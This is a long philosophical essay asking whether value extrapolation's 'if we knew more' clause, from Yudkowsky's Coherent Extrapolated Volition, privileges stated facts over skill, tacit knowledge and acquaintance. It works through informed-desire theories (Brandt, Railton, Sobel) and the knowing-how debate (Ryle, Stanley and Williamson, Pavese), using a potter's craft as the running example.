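# Does "if we knew more" favour facts over practical knowledge? Tacit, craft, oral and land-based knowing in value extrapolation

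## What does "if we knew more" ask for, and what is the worry?

Value extrapolation means working out what a person or group would want under better conditions than their present ones, and treating the answer as a guide to what they value. One of those conditions is usually that they know more. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if, among other things, "we knew more". But people can state only some of what they know in sentences, and other knowledge lies in manual skill, in songs and rituals, or in long familiarity with a stretch of coast. An extrapolation built around knowing more might add only what can be stated, and the added facts might even weaken values that depend on the other kinds of knowledge.

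The case for extrapolating people's values starts from the problem that people ask for things because of mistaken beliefs, and an AI that simply obeyed would act on those mistakes. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI that helps people flourish, traces the proposal to the thought that people's current wishes are probably confused, biased and ignorant. Yudkowsky thinks a fixed list of moral rules would be no safer, because the programmers would build in the moral errors of their own time. His example is segregated buses, which many Americans accepted within living memory. Anthropic still uses the idea in the document that sets out how its AI model Claude should behave. If no universal ethics exists, Anthropic wants Claude to be good by the standard of a "basin of consensus" that humanity's moral traditions would reach by growing in ways people endorse.

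### One missing fact

The deliberately poetic 2004 formula defines coherent extrapolated volition as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", came closer to being the people we would like to be, and "had grown up farther together". An AI would look for where the extrapolation settles on an answer and where people's wishes agree. It would extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people would want it to.

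Yudkowsky explains the clause with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, and if Fred knew that, he would ask for box B. So, in the sense that matters to someone trying to help him, Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky adds only that if Fred refused even to consider that he might be wrong, and would still be indignant at finding box A empty, his wishes on the matter would be "muddled".

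In this example, Fred's goal stays the same. He only replaces a false belief about the diamond with a true one, and his request changes to match. The fact is short, anyone can check it by lifting a lid, and Fred needs no practice to learn it. So the example shows how extrapolation corrects a choice of means, but not how it should handle knowledge that bears on the end itself (whether diamonds are worth wanting) or knowledge that takes years to acquire.

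Later explanations follow the same pattern. *Normative extrapolated volition*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator has lemonade but no orange juice. On this reasoning, the friend would have asked for lemonade if they had known. The page also allows other directions of extrapolation, such as hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. But it illustrates self-understanding with a person looking at a printout of their own emotions, so even self-knowledge takes the form of a document.

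Yudkowsky ties the clause to facts again when he explains why people who disagree today might agree once extrapolated. Some disagreements come from different guesses about "simple questions of fact", and knowing more would remove those. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, gives the clause a slightly wider reading, in which knowing more and thinking faster presuppose accuracy and competence, both of which can be checked against the outside world. Competence at least leaves room for skill, since we can check a potter's work by seeing whether the pot leaks, just as we can check a guess about what is in a box by opening it.

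### The Fred who needs more than facts

A few pages before the definition, Yudkowsky introduces another Fred who is much harder to help. He is a hunter-gatherer from the fictional "Islets of Langerhans", where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. The question for his volition is what the code of a safe AI should look like. Here Fred "needs more than knowledge of simple facts". He would have to learn whole disciplines, answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, "acquire new skills", think about where humanity might be heading, and perhaps become smarter. Even a successful crash course would take years, and different possible future Freds would write different code. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them, because they would have rejected so many of the Islets' beliefs.

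So on Yudkowsky's own account, facts are not enough for hard questions. Yet he returns to the example of the boxes to define "knew more", and he gives the skills no clause of their own. They might fall under "grown up farther together", which covers what people become through living with others, or under the wish to be a better person, but he does not assign them to either.

The unschooled man is also the one who learns. Fred's people presumably know how to track animals, find water and judge the weather, but the paper never presents this as knowledge that other people lack. The only Islets thinking it describes is a belief in "celestial beings of pure energy", which Fred later recognises as a myth.

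This worry can be overstated. Fred lacked the relevant knowledge because the question was about AI code. If it had been about tracking an antelope, the programmer would have needed the crash course. The formula also applies to everyone, and Yudkowsky explicitly wants it applied to himself, to escape errors he cannot see. When he guesses which present habits might horrify a wiser humanity, he lists ignorance of basic physics, but also sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. Someone who took schooled, factory-supplied people as the standard would be unlikely to include those last two. Still, the list is a passing remark, and the boxes are the only example in the definition itself.

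### What a potter knows

A potter has all three kinds of knowledge at issue. She knows that a wall of uneven thickness is more likely to crack as it dries. This is propositional knowledge, knowledge that something is the case, and she can pass it to a stranger in one sentence. She also knows how to pull up an even wall, which is know-how. And she knows this clay, this wheel and the woman who taught her because she has spent years with them, which philosophers call acquaintance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* opens with the same division, then immediately describes a dispute about it. Intellectualists hold that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge, while their opponents, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, hold that the two are distinct.

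Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder uses but has not stated, or cannot fully state. In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Our potter feels the wall begin to wobble and eases the pressure before she could say what she felt. Some tacit knowledge could be stated if somebody asked the right question, but some may never be fully put into words. "Practice-based knowledge" here means the know-how, tacit knowledge and acquaintance that people gain by taking part in a practice.

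*How Can Ten Fingers Shape a Pot?* reports an experiment in which expert potters in France and India threw vessels to match the same flat picture of a sphere. A significant number of hand positions were specific to one culture or the other. The French potters also differed more among themselves than the Indian potters did, and one of them, when throwing small spheres, used hand positions more like those of the Indian potters than those of the other French potters. Even an exact description of the finished pots would leave out all of these differences, though a description of the potters' hands could capture some of them.

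Reading such a description may not enable anyone to throw a pot. *Assessing the influence of culture on craft skills*, a study of Nepalese potters, reports that shaping skills take months or years of deliberate practice to acquire, with guidance from other people. Beginners can make visible progress sooner. In *Neural plasticity in early potters*, people who trained in making pottery went from thin, irregular, curved coils of clay to thicker, even, straight ones, while a control group's coils stayed as irregular as before. This is good evidence that practice works, but it does not show that words could never teach the same skill. A comparison with people who had only studied a good manual would be more informative.

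### Spread and distance

The potter's case matters for what Yudkowsky calls "spread", the extent to which an extrapolated wish becomes unpredictable because it depends on chance, on things nobody knows, or on calculations too hard to carry out. For example, there is spread if the best available prediction is that you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

"Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, together with how firm the steps towards it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the wish looked obvious in hindsight. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible, which is worse than finding it outrageous. Fred's wish for box B is at short distance. His views on AI code are at long distance and also have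 a lot of spread. Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Distance, defined this way, is awkward for practice-based knowledge. Suppose an office worker would want to arrange her life around pottery if she had practised it for ten years. Her reasons may lie largely in what the work is like when it goes well, and perhaps no explanation would persuade her present self. Her wish then counts as distant, although any potter would understand it, whereas a wish that changes because of one figure in a report counts as near. The medium grade of distance reduces the problem somewhat, since "extended education" could include an apprenticeship. The classification mattered in the first version of the proposal, where distance and spread reduced the AI's licence to do something positive much faster than its licence to prevent something. Yudkowsky made that rule optional before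 the paper was published.

### Three claims

Some notation helps to state the worry. Write W(p, K) for what person p would want given the information set K. (The formula is shorthand and does not come from the 2004 paper.) If K₀ is what Fred believes at the start, W(Fred, K₀) is box A. Replace his false belief about the diamond with the true one, call the result K₁, and W(Fred, K₁) is box B. Under the "knew more" clause the AI works from a better K than people now have. The worry is about what may enter K and what happens to people's wishes when it does, and it comes apart into three claims:

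1. Selection: K admits only facts that somebody has already stated.

2. Format: practice-based knowledge enters K only after somebody has turned it into statements.

3. Erosion: adding facts to K weakens values that a practice sustains, even where those values rested on no false belief.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. An AI that drew on published science and never consulted a potter would make the selection claim true without restating anything. An AI that interviewed every living potter, filmed their hands and wrote everything down would go well beyond what people had already stated, but what it gathered would all be in the form of statements, so the format claim would be true. If an AI could somehow model people with the potter's skill intact, the selection and format claims would both be false, but those people might still lose interest in throwing pots after learning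 exactly how a factory makes a better mug for less. An AI could also ignore skill altogether and do no damage. For example, Fred's skill at tracking has no bearing on where the diamond is.

The notation hides a difficulty about where skill belongs. Learning that the diamond is in box B changes only K, but learning to throw a pot may change p, because it alters what she notices and what she can do. In that case skill could never have been part of K, and a clause about knowing more leaves it out even though nobody decided to exclude it. If the intellectualists are right, skill belongs in K with the other facts, and leaving it out is simply an oversight. Older philosophical theories of informed desire face the same choice. Yudkowsky's answers to readers suggest that he would allow p to change, since the extrapolated people he describes also get decades of growing up.

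The charge that the clause is biased is so far unproven, and each of its three parts could fail. The selection claim fails if a fair reading of "knew more" includes skill. The format claim could be true but harmless if restating a skill loses nothing that bears on what people want. The erosion claim is the most ambitious because it depends on both a cause and an effect.

An early argument for erosion appears in *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post that compares a hunter-gatherer who cares about hunting with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract puzzle. The post argues that if the hunter is given the other man's education and circumstances, he will come to care about the puzzle, but this does not mean that he secretly wanted it all along. One commenter replied that the better-informed self's role is to advise the less informed self, and that someone who has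 no wish to see a film twice can still recommend it. That seems right about films, but the reply is weaker for hunting, because the adviser must still think hunting worthwhile in order to recommend it, and whether he would is the point in dispute.

The post has its own weakness, though. One of its examples is that supermarket meat changes the value of hunting, but a supermarket changes what the hunter needs as well as what he knows. A hunter who had only heard of distant supermarkets would still have a family to feed. Evidence for erosion has to separate the effect of the information from the effects of the shops, wages and schools that tend to arrive with it.

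It also has to set aside correction, the loss of a value because it rested on a false belief. If Fred valued a ritual only for curing fevers and dropped it on finding that it didn't cure them, few people would count that against knowing more. Some values also survive the loss of the belief that came with them. In Yudkowsky's story, Fred hopes to become one of the celestial beings and be free of hatred, and that hope grows stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in the beings. Fred is fictional, though, and real communities may lose such values along with the beliefs.

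## Do theories of informed desire count anything besides facts?

Philosophers were debating what people would want if they knew more long before anyone proposed building the idea into an AI. They were asking what makes something good for a person. The simplest desire-based answer is that whatever you want is good for you, but people want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. To handle such cases, many philosophers adopted full-information accounts, on which what is good for you is what you would want, or want yourself to want, if you were fully informed. They differ a good deal on what that information consists of, and the strictest answer comes close to the bias that critics suspect in the "knew more"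 clause.

### Brandt's test

Richard Brandt gives the strict version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace "good" with "rationally desired", where a desire is rational if a person would still have it knowing the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt's list of what a person may draw on: "the propositions accepted by the science of [his] day", factual propositions justified by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic.

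Brandt called his test "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, and any desire that would not survive this counts as irrational. Sennett writes in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt took the idea from real therapies but kept only the parts that confront a patient with facts and logic. Brandt ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, outside reward or punishment, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation.

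An apprenticeship contains nearly everything on Brandt's list of exclusions. A potter's apprentice copies her teacher because everyone in the workshop knows the teacher is good. The teacher calls one wall "lazy" and another "honest", and rewards the apprentice with a nod or better clay once her walls stop collapsing. An hour of kneading may leave her calm and attentive in a way that reading about kneading would not. Brandt would exclude the teacher's standing, the vocabulary, the reward and probably the calm. He would keep the facts the teacher could write down, such as that uneven walls crack.

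Brandt's rules would exclude even more of a ceremony. Suppose elders lead it, its songs contain praise and blame, and two days of fasting change how everyone feels. An outsider could learn that the participants fast and that they report feeling close to their dead, but he could not fast with them and let the feeling influence what he wants.

Brandt had a good reason for this, because each thing he excluded can bring somebody's values into the test. A revered teacher can make a student want almost anything, and fasting can instil a cult's values as effectively as a village's. Brandt was trying to define "good" by which desires survive exposure to the facts, so a test that already contained opinions about what is good would have been circular. This reason for excluding much of an apprenticeship doesn't assume that potters know little.

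Brandt counted a desire as rational unless the facts would extinguish it, and he accepted that this covers likings that people learned so firmly in childhood that nothing can shift them. So if a potter still wants to throw pots after facing every relevant fact, her desire is rational, even if she first picked it up from a prestigious teacher. A desire can also qualify if the facts would produce it, but this doesn't help an office worker who has never practised pottery and would love it only after ten years at the wheel, because the facts alone would not give him the desire. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, points out that if desires were settled traits of character, exposure to facts could not generate them, because they would require habituation.

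On one point, Brandt favours experience over what people are told. In Piper's summary, the desires he counts as mistaken include those that come from advertising or cultural bias rather than from experience of the thing itself, such as disliking a low-prestige occupation that may be satisfying in practice. Plenty of manual work has low prestige, so this part of the theory supports the potter against people who look down on her.

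But Brandt's (1980) *Is Ethics a Science?* also shows how quickly an outsider can dismiss a practice. Brandt thinks it obvious that informed, rational people would not want a moral code that made anyone feel guilty about enjoying themselves on the Sabbath, because he thinks the guilt causes needless suffering. He doesn't ask what people who keep the Sabbath think the restraint is for. Many of them could presumably tell him in plain sentences, so his own rules would have allowed him to ask.

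Sennett doubts that facts alone are enough. Some of the therapies behind Brandt's idea combine information with relaxation or hypnosis, apparently because a relaxed patient is more receptive, so their success is weak evidence for what information does by itself. Sennett also asks whether vividness, repetition and good timing are "cognitive" at all, since people don't normally need to hear a fact many times to believe it. If Brandt can allow these, his exclusion of the other influences looks arbitrary.

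Sennett also objects that drugs and conditioning can change what people want, yet nobody concludes from a drug's success that the lost desire was a mistake. Brandt needs an argument that repeated, vivid facts expose an error instead of merely disrupting the way desires normally form, and Sennett finds none. If a hunter's love of hunting erodes after his thousandth vivid reminder of the supermarket, we can't tell from that alone whether he has seen something true about hunting or has simply been worn down.

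### Mill's judges and Railton's traveller

John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century test helped inspire the full-information accounts, but it relies on acquaintance with the options. In Sobel's reconstruction, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for the person's well-being. By this test, a person who has only read about pottery is not competent to judge it. On Piper's reading, Mill also thought that education and experience enable the judges to recognise which pleasures are higher. Brandt gives experienced people no such authority, because his test only checks which desires remain at the end.

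Mill's test is weak in practice because few people know both a potter's life and a clerk's life well, and most who do came to one of them late. But the test shows that the tradition included acquaintance from early on. Later in the same century, Henry Sidgwick also wanted the person to have "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like.

Peter Railton's account falls somewhere between Mill's and Brandt's. On his view, your good is what you would want your actual self to want if you were "fully and vividly informed" about yourself and your circumstances and made no errors in reasoning. Your informed self need not want the same things for itself.

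Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and wants milk. He is dehydrated, so clear liquids would help him and milk would not. An informed Lonnie would therefore want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids. So far, as with Fred's diamond, the missing knowledge is a fact.

But Railton also describes how Lonnie might come to want the right drinks without anyone telling him anything. He happens to drink something clear and feels better. The same thing happens on later trips, and eventually, when he is ill, he wants clear drinks instead of milk. Zhuang (2025) notes in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that this change may be conscious or unconscious. Lonnie ends up wanting what his informed self would have recommended, although he may never have had a true thought about dehydration.

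Railton uses this story to explain how people's wants can come to fit their interests, not to define the informed self, so it doesn't show that habit counts as information in his theory. Still, the story shows that he regarded trial and repetition as a way of finding out what is good for you. A community's food customs could hold the results of many such trials even if none of its members could explain them.

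### The same facts in different forms

Brandt and Railton both ask for vivid information. Velleman objected that the same facts can move a person's desires differently depending on how someone presents them. Loeb (1995) raised a similar objection to full-information theories in general.

Suppose the office worker wants to know what a potter's life involves. You could give her a table of hours, income and back injuries, or show her a long film of one potter's working life that includes the same facts. Both are accurate, and you could make either as vivid as you liked. Yet she might want that life after seeing the film but not after reading the table.

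The earlier notation, W(p, K), omits r, the way the information is represented. What she would want is W(p, K, r). If W(p, K, r₁) differs from W(p, K, r₂), then K alone doesn't determine what she would want, and somebody has to choose r. Anyone who chooses the "ideal" representation has to explain what it is ideal for. If the answer is that it produces the right desires, this brings back Brandt's circularity problem.

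The format claim therefore concerns what people would want, as well as how knowledge is stored. If form affects desire, an extrapolation that presents everything as statements is limited to one r, and it may reach answers that the film, or a year at the wheel, would not have produced. We can't learn from a thought experiment how often this would happen. People might well react the same way to most facts however they learned them. Fred, for example, will go to box B whether he reads a note or sees a photograph.

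Loeb also objected to limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for someone would then depend, implausibly, on when they lived. It would also depend on what scientists had studied by then. Brandt reduces this problem by also allowing facts supported by public evidence. If fishers know that a channel is dangerous at low tide, an outsider can check this, so the fact can be included even if no scientist has written about it. This helps less when someone needs ten years of training to check a claim.

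### Learning about a life by report or by living it

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) considered how the informed self might find out what each possible life is like, and concluded that the full-information approach is unworkable.

If the informed self gets a report on each life, he remains ignorant of anything a person has to experience to understand. If he instead lives the lives himself, one after another, the earlier ones interfere with the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After several lives full of kissing, nobody can discover what it would be like to kiss a particular person having never kissed anyone. The same difficulty affects any way of life that depends partly on what people in it have not seen. An informed self who has spent forty years using factory-made mugs can't simply step into the position of a potter who has never come across one.

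This is a form of path dependence, in which the result depends on the order in which knowledge is added. Removing the memory of each life before the next begins would prevent the interference. But eventually the informed self has to remember all the lives together to compare them. He will then recall many past selves who each judged by different standards, and he will need a further standard to decide between them.

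Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubted that one person could hold all those points of view at once. She was thinking of choices that would make us different people, such as between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts such choices with choosing an ice cream flavour. Choosing liquorice over peach leaves your tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" means cultivating or stifling some sensibilities. Fully appreciating either life normally takes a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

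Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that he is impossible. Her arguments also apply only to theories that demand complete information. If "full information" meant everything a particular person is capable of knowing, Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the result.

That reply suits value extrapolation well, because Yudkowsky's clause is about what we would want if we knew *more*. An AI could model the office worker after ten years as a potter and, separately, after ten years as a nurse. If the two versions of her recommended different lives, it could record the disagreement as spread and leave it unresolved. Such comparisons would be rough, but people can prefer a month of good novels to a month of toothache without a complete ranking of possible lives.

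Someone who wants to keep K purely factual could also argue that the informed self doesn't need the experience, only the knowledge *that* she would love pottery after ten years. People often rely on such facts. Sobel mentions travellers who ask locals with similar tastes where to eat. "You would love it after ten years" is a proposition, so it can go into K like any other.

A theory that counts only facts can take account of practice by including the fact of what a person would want after practising. But anyone who lets that fact guide her has already treated her practised self as the one whose wants count. So the data an AI works from is a separate matter from the experience it assumes the people it models have had. An AI might work only from written statements and still predict what someone would want after ten years at a potter's wheel. Another might have hours of film of potters' hands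 and use it only to predict what people would want after reading a report. The second AI would be more biased towards facts over practical knowledge, even though it has richer data.

### Does the informed self speak for the present one?

Rosati also objected that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Suppose a man keeps telling his friends their faults. His informed self needs empathy to understand what this does to them. If the man has no empathy, he may not care what his informed self wants for him. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself who loves chocolate recommends it.

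Zhuang raises a similar difficulty in a recent objection to Railton. David is miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and he doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is good for him in itself. Informed David would then want him to want to go to the festival. But Railton's informed self has only descriptive information, which is free of value judgements, and Zhuang asks how anyone could tell from this what informed David would want.

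Zhuang considers three possibilities and raises a problem for each. If outsiders can't tell, David's good seems to rest on an unexplained personal liking, and the account may be circular. If outsiders can tell because David is already a fan of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, contrary to Railton's aims. This possibility also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it. If outsiders can tell because David would become a fan once fully informed, it is unclear why this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing about music, any reason to go.

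The charge of circularity is the weakest part. As Zhuang allows, Railton can reply that there is a fact about what is good for David even if nobody knows it. That may defend a theory of what goodness is, but it won't help an AI, which has to discover that fact before it can act on it. The problem of the David who feels nothing is more serious, especially for practice-based values, because people who have never taken part in a practice are the least likely to already care about it.

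Sobel (2009) has a good answer for easy cases. When a parent says "try it, you might like it", the child has a reason to try the food even before wanting it, and saying so doesn't ignore who the child is. Butter pecan ice cream can suit you even if you have never thought about it. But the child finds out with one spoonful and stays much the same. If David needed ten years of listening to become a fan, and those years changed his friends and his habits of attention, he could more reasonably ask whether the benefit would be his.

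### What the information is for

Without a reason to prefer informed desires, there is no principled way to decide what K should include. Enoch (2005) argued in *Why idealize?* that most philosophers who base a person's good on desires have no such reason.

Enoch compares desires to a watch. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would be no defect, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Similarly, if desires make things good, it is hard to see why anyone should improve them first. Improving them makes sense if there is already a right answer for them to match, but then they only detect what is good.

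Another possible justification for appealing to informed desires is that they may give more plausible verdicts, but Enoch thinks a theory needs some further support. A third is that people already try to imagine their options fully before they trust what they want. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps falsely, that there are independent truths about value. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel replies that this exception is large, because several leading defenders of informed-desire theories, including Brandt and Railton, presented their theories in that spirit.

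Sobel also offers a justification for idealisation that he thinks Enoch missed. Testers who carefully check which ice cream you like best would clean your palate between flavours, make sure you are equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case leftover toothpaste spoils the first one. They can do this without any idea of which flavour you will prefer. Their aim is to give you an accurate impression of each one. Similarly, the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, and information lets her desire respond to the marriage she would actually have. Sobel says the relevant facts include an accurate impression of what the option would feel like. He adds that a form of idealisation loses this justification to the extent that it can't guarantee such an impression.

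Other philosophers had already required less than knowledge of every true proposition. As Sobel notes, David Lewis required only completely accurate powers of imagination, and Bernard Williams required only the absence of false beliefs. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Sobel's argument does leave a gap. He explains why informed desires are more truly *for* their objects, but someone could accept that and still ask why it should make those objects good for the person. Still, accuracy is the most convincing reason in this debate for asking what people would want if they knew more, and it fits the case of Fred and the diamond.

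If the purpose of adding information to K is to help p grasp accurately what an option would be like, then facts are not always enough. For some options, such as tasting pineapple, a description doesn't give p that grasp. Unless K includes the experience, or something that gives an equally accurate grasp, p is judging an option that she has misimagined. This argument depends only on the reason for adding facts, so it needs no special respect for craft or ceremony.

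One taste may be enough to learn what pineapple tastes like, but one afternoon at the potter's wheel mostly teaches a beginner what it is like when the clay collapses. To find out what throwing is like when it goes well, she has to be able to throw well. So even if all know-how consisted of facts, she would still need the skill to have the experience, and Brandt's rules would not let her acquire that skill.

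The conclusion is conditional, because whether description is enough depends on the case. If a good film and a lively imagination gave the office worker an accurate grasp of a potter's life, she would need no apprenticeship. Sobel's reasoning also excludes some facts from K. Knowing the exact mineral content of a glaze probably wouldn't help her decide whether she wants the life. It is less clear whether K should include the price of factory mugs. The price doesn't change how the clay feels, but a life spent making things that a factory makes better and for less money is arguably a different life, and she would probably want to know that.

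Sobel's argument is also narrower than the "knew more" clause. He defends it for well-being, where the question is what an option would be like as part of one's own life, although he believes it extends to reasons for action. People also want things they will never experience, such as a river that still runs clean in three hundred years. Knowing the river for a long time might well change that wish, but an argument about forecasting one's own experience doesn't show that it should.

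Sobel's argument also does not resolve Brandt's worry about values. Ten years in a workshop would give the apprentice her teacher's opinions as well as an accurate idea of the work. We can partly decide which influences to admit by whether they make her idea of the work more accurate. She learns what throwing is like when the teacher steadies her hands as the wall of the pot rises, but not from the teacher's contempt for people who buy factory mugs. These kinds of influence are harder to separate in a ceremony. Brandt excluded induced feelings as a source of distortion, but if those feelings are a large part of what taking part is like, someone who has never had them does not have an accurate forecast of it.

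## Can skill and tacit knowledge be restated as facts?

Someone who wants K to contain only facts can still argue that the potter's skill consists of facts, which she happened to learn at the wheel instead of from a book. A long enough list of facts would then include everything she knows. Gilbert Ryle argued against this view in the 1940s, and most philosophers sided with him for decades. It has had able defenders again since about 2000. But even if they are right, it might still be impossible to pass on the potter's skill by writing it down.

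### Ryle's regress

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the idea that what makes an action intelligent is a thought that comes before it. On this picture, a good potter first considers a rule, such as "press more gently near the rim", and then obeys it. Ryle's main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering a proposition about how to do it.

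2. Considering a proposition is itself something people do well or badly. The potter might call to mind a rule about glazing when she needs one about pressure.

3. So before she can consider the right rule intelligently, she must consider a further proposition about which rule to consider.

4. Considering that proposition also takes intelligence, so she needs yet another one, and so on. She never gets to touch the clay.

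Ryle compares this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money to begin with. People do act intelligently, so some intelligent action must begin without a prior thought about how to do it. A similar regress arises after the potter has chosen her rule. She still has to apply it, and if that took another proposition about how to apply rules, she would have to apply that one too.

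Ryle also imagines a clever chess player who tells a weak opponent every rule, tactic and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly. He may not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or he may not see how to use it. In another example, which Ryle took from Lewis Carroll, a pupil understands an argument's premises and its conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of the same kind won't help, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

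Modern intellectualists have a good reply to the regress argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument assumes people must contemplate a proposition to use it, and Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that they don't. You can use your knowledge that turning the knob opens the door while you walk out thinking about something else. If the potter uses her facts this way, no regress begins. Ryle's defenders can answer that people must still know how to use a fact. But then people presumably must also know how to use their know-how, so Ryle faces a regress of his own.

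Ryle was also arguing against a narrower view than the one today's intellectualists defend. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* points out, he used "knowledge-that" to mean considering instructions in order to guide one's actions. His argument works against the claim that a potter has to recite rules to herself as she works, but it leaves open whether she knows facts she never recites.

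The chess example is harder to answer and matters more for value extrapolation. An AI could add every known chess maxim to a person's K, and the person it models could still play badly.

Ryle thought that people can always explain, at least in principle, why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that recipes and fishing manuals do this for learners. But he pointed out that somebody had to be able to cook before anyone could write the recipe.

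Ryle also argued that knowing facts depends on know-how. Suppose a man has memorised the distance from Oxford to Henley. Someone tells him how far Nettlebed is from Henley, and he can't work out how far Nettlebed is from Oxford. Ryle would say that he no longer really knows the distance from Oxford to Henley, because he can't do anything with it. So p must already contain some know-how for the facts in K to be useful.

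### Knowing a way to swim

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in *Knowing How* (2001), starting from grammar. If Kristen knows when the film starts, she knows a fact that answers a question, such as that it starts at six. They argue that knowing how follows the same pattern. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, sets out their analysis, which in its simplest form is:

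S knows how to F if and only if, for some way w, S knows that w is a way for S to F.

S need not be able to describe w. While making an espresso, a barista may know only that *this* is a way to make one. Stanley's example is a punch-drunk boxer who acts out his technique and says that this is how he fights left-handers. Since he knows *that* this is how he does it, his knowledge counts as propositional. But if someone writes his sentence down, "this" no longer points to anything.

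The argument from grammar is weaker than it looks in English. Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something, and that verb never takes a that-clause or a question. Intellectualists reply that if the Russian sentence is true whenever its English translation is, the same analysis should apply to both. They may be right, but the nature of a potter's skill seems unlikely to depend on how these sentences are analysed.

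Evidence from psychology is also open to both readings. A patient known as HM could not form new memories of facts after brain surgery. He still got better over ten trials at tracing a five-pointed star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror. He seemed to gain skill without learning any new facts. But somebody had to tell him what the task was before each trial, so intellectualists reply that his performance also drew on facts.

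The main difficulty for the analysis is that knowing the fact does not seem to be enough for having the skill, which is called the sufficiency problem. Suppose your swimming instructor points at a swimmer and tells you that you could swim that way too. You believe her, and she is right. You now know that this is a way for you to swim, but you might still drown if you fell into the pool.

Stanley and Williamson answer that you have to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. In their example, John sees a man with burning trousers through what he takes to be a window. It is really a mirror, and the man is John. He has a true belief about his own trousers, but he thinks of their owner as "that man" and not as "me", so he does nothing to save himself. Similarly, a learner at the poolside thinks of w as "what that swimmer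 is doing", while a swimmer thinks of it practically. The full analysis becomes:

A person knows how to do something if and only if there is some way of doing it that they know, under a practical mode of presentation, to be a way for them to do it.

Glick, in *Practical modes of presentation*, objects that this names the missing ingredient without explaining it. John would put out the fire if he thought of the man in the mirror as himself, but nobody would tell a man who can't wiggle his ears that he could do it just by thinking about wiggling differently.

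Stanley and Williamson say that a practical mode of presentation brings certain dispositions with it. But they also think people can know how to do things they are unable to do, and Glick asks what the dispositions could be in such cases. He compares two people in their eighties, a former ski jumper with a perfect memory and someone who has read a great deal about ski jumping but never tried it. Neither can do a triple back flip. If the former jumper still knows how to do one and the other person doesn't, they should differ in what they are disposed to do now, and it is hard to say what the difference is.

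Glick's most important objection is about the order of explanation. A pianist can think of a difficult passage as "these movements" because she can play it. Intellectualists need that thought to be part of her know-how, but it may simply be a result. Glick finds no argument in the literature that rules this out.

Stanley later tried to do without practical modes of presentation. On his revised view, the learner at the poolside knows only how she could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. Glick offers a counterexample to this too. Mary, a skilled swimmer, forgets how she swims, though her body hasn't changed. She watches a recording of herself swimming the day before and learns that this is how she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

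The best intellectualist reply comes from Carlotta Pavese, who models practical ways of thinking on computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations a particular machine can carry out and specifies how to combine them. Similarly, a potter might represent "raise the wall" as a series of presses and lifts that her hands can already perform. She can use the instruction "ease off when the clay starts to waver", but a beginner who can't yet feel the clay waver can't. Pavese's account improves on Stanley and Williamson's because it explains what a practical way of thinking contains and why anyone who has it can do the task.

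In *Practical Modes of Presentation. Some Remarks on the Intellectualism vs. Anti-Intellectualism Debate*, Rusu doubts that the model applies to everything. Playing tennis may involve following rules, but raising a hand or chewing is less likely to. Treating the brain's commands to muscles as propositions may also stretch the idea of a proposition too far. And on Pavese's account, anyone who knows how to do something can do it intentionally, a claim many intellectualists had denied.

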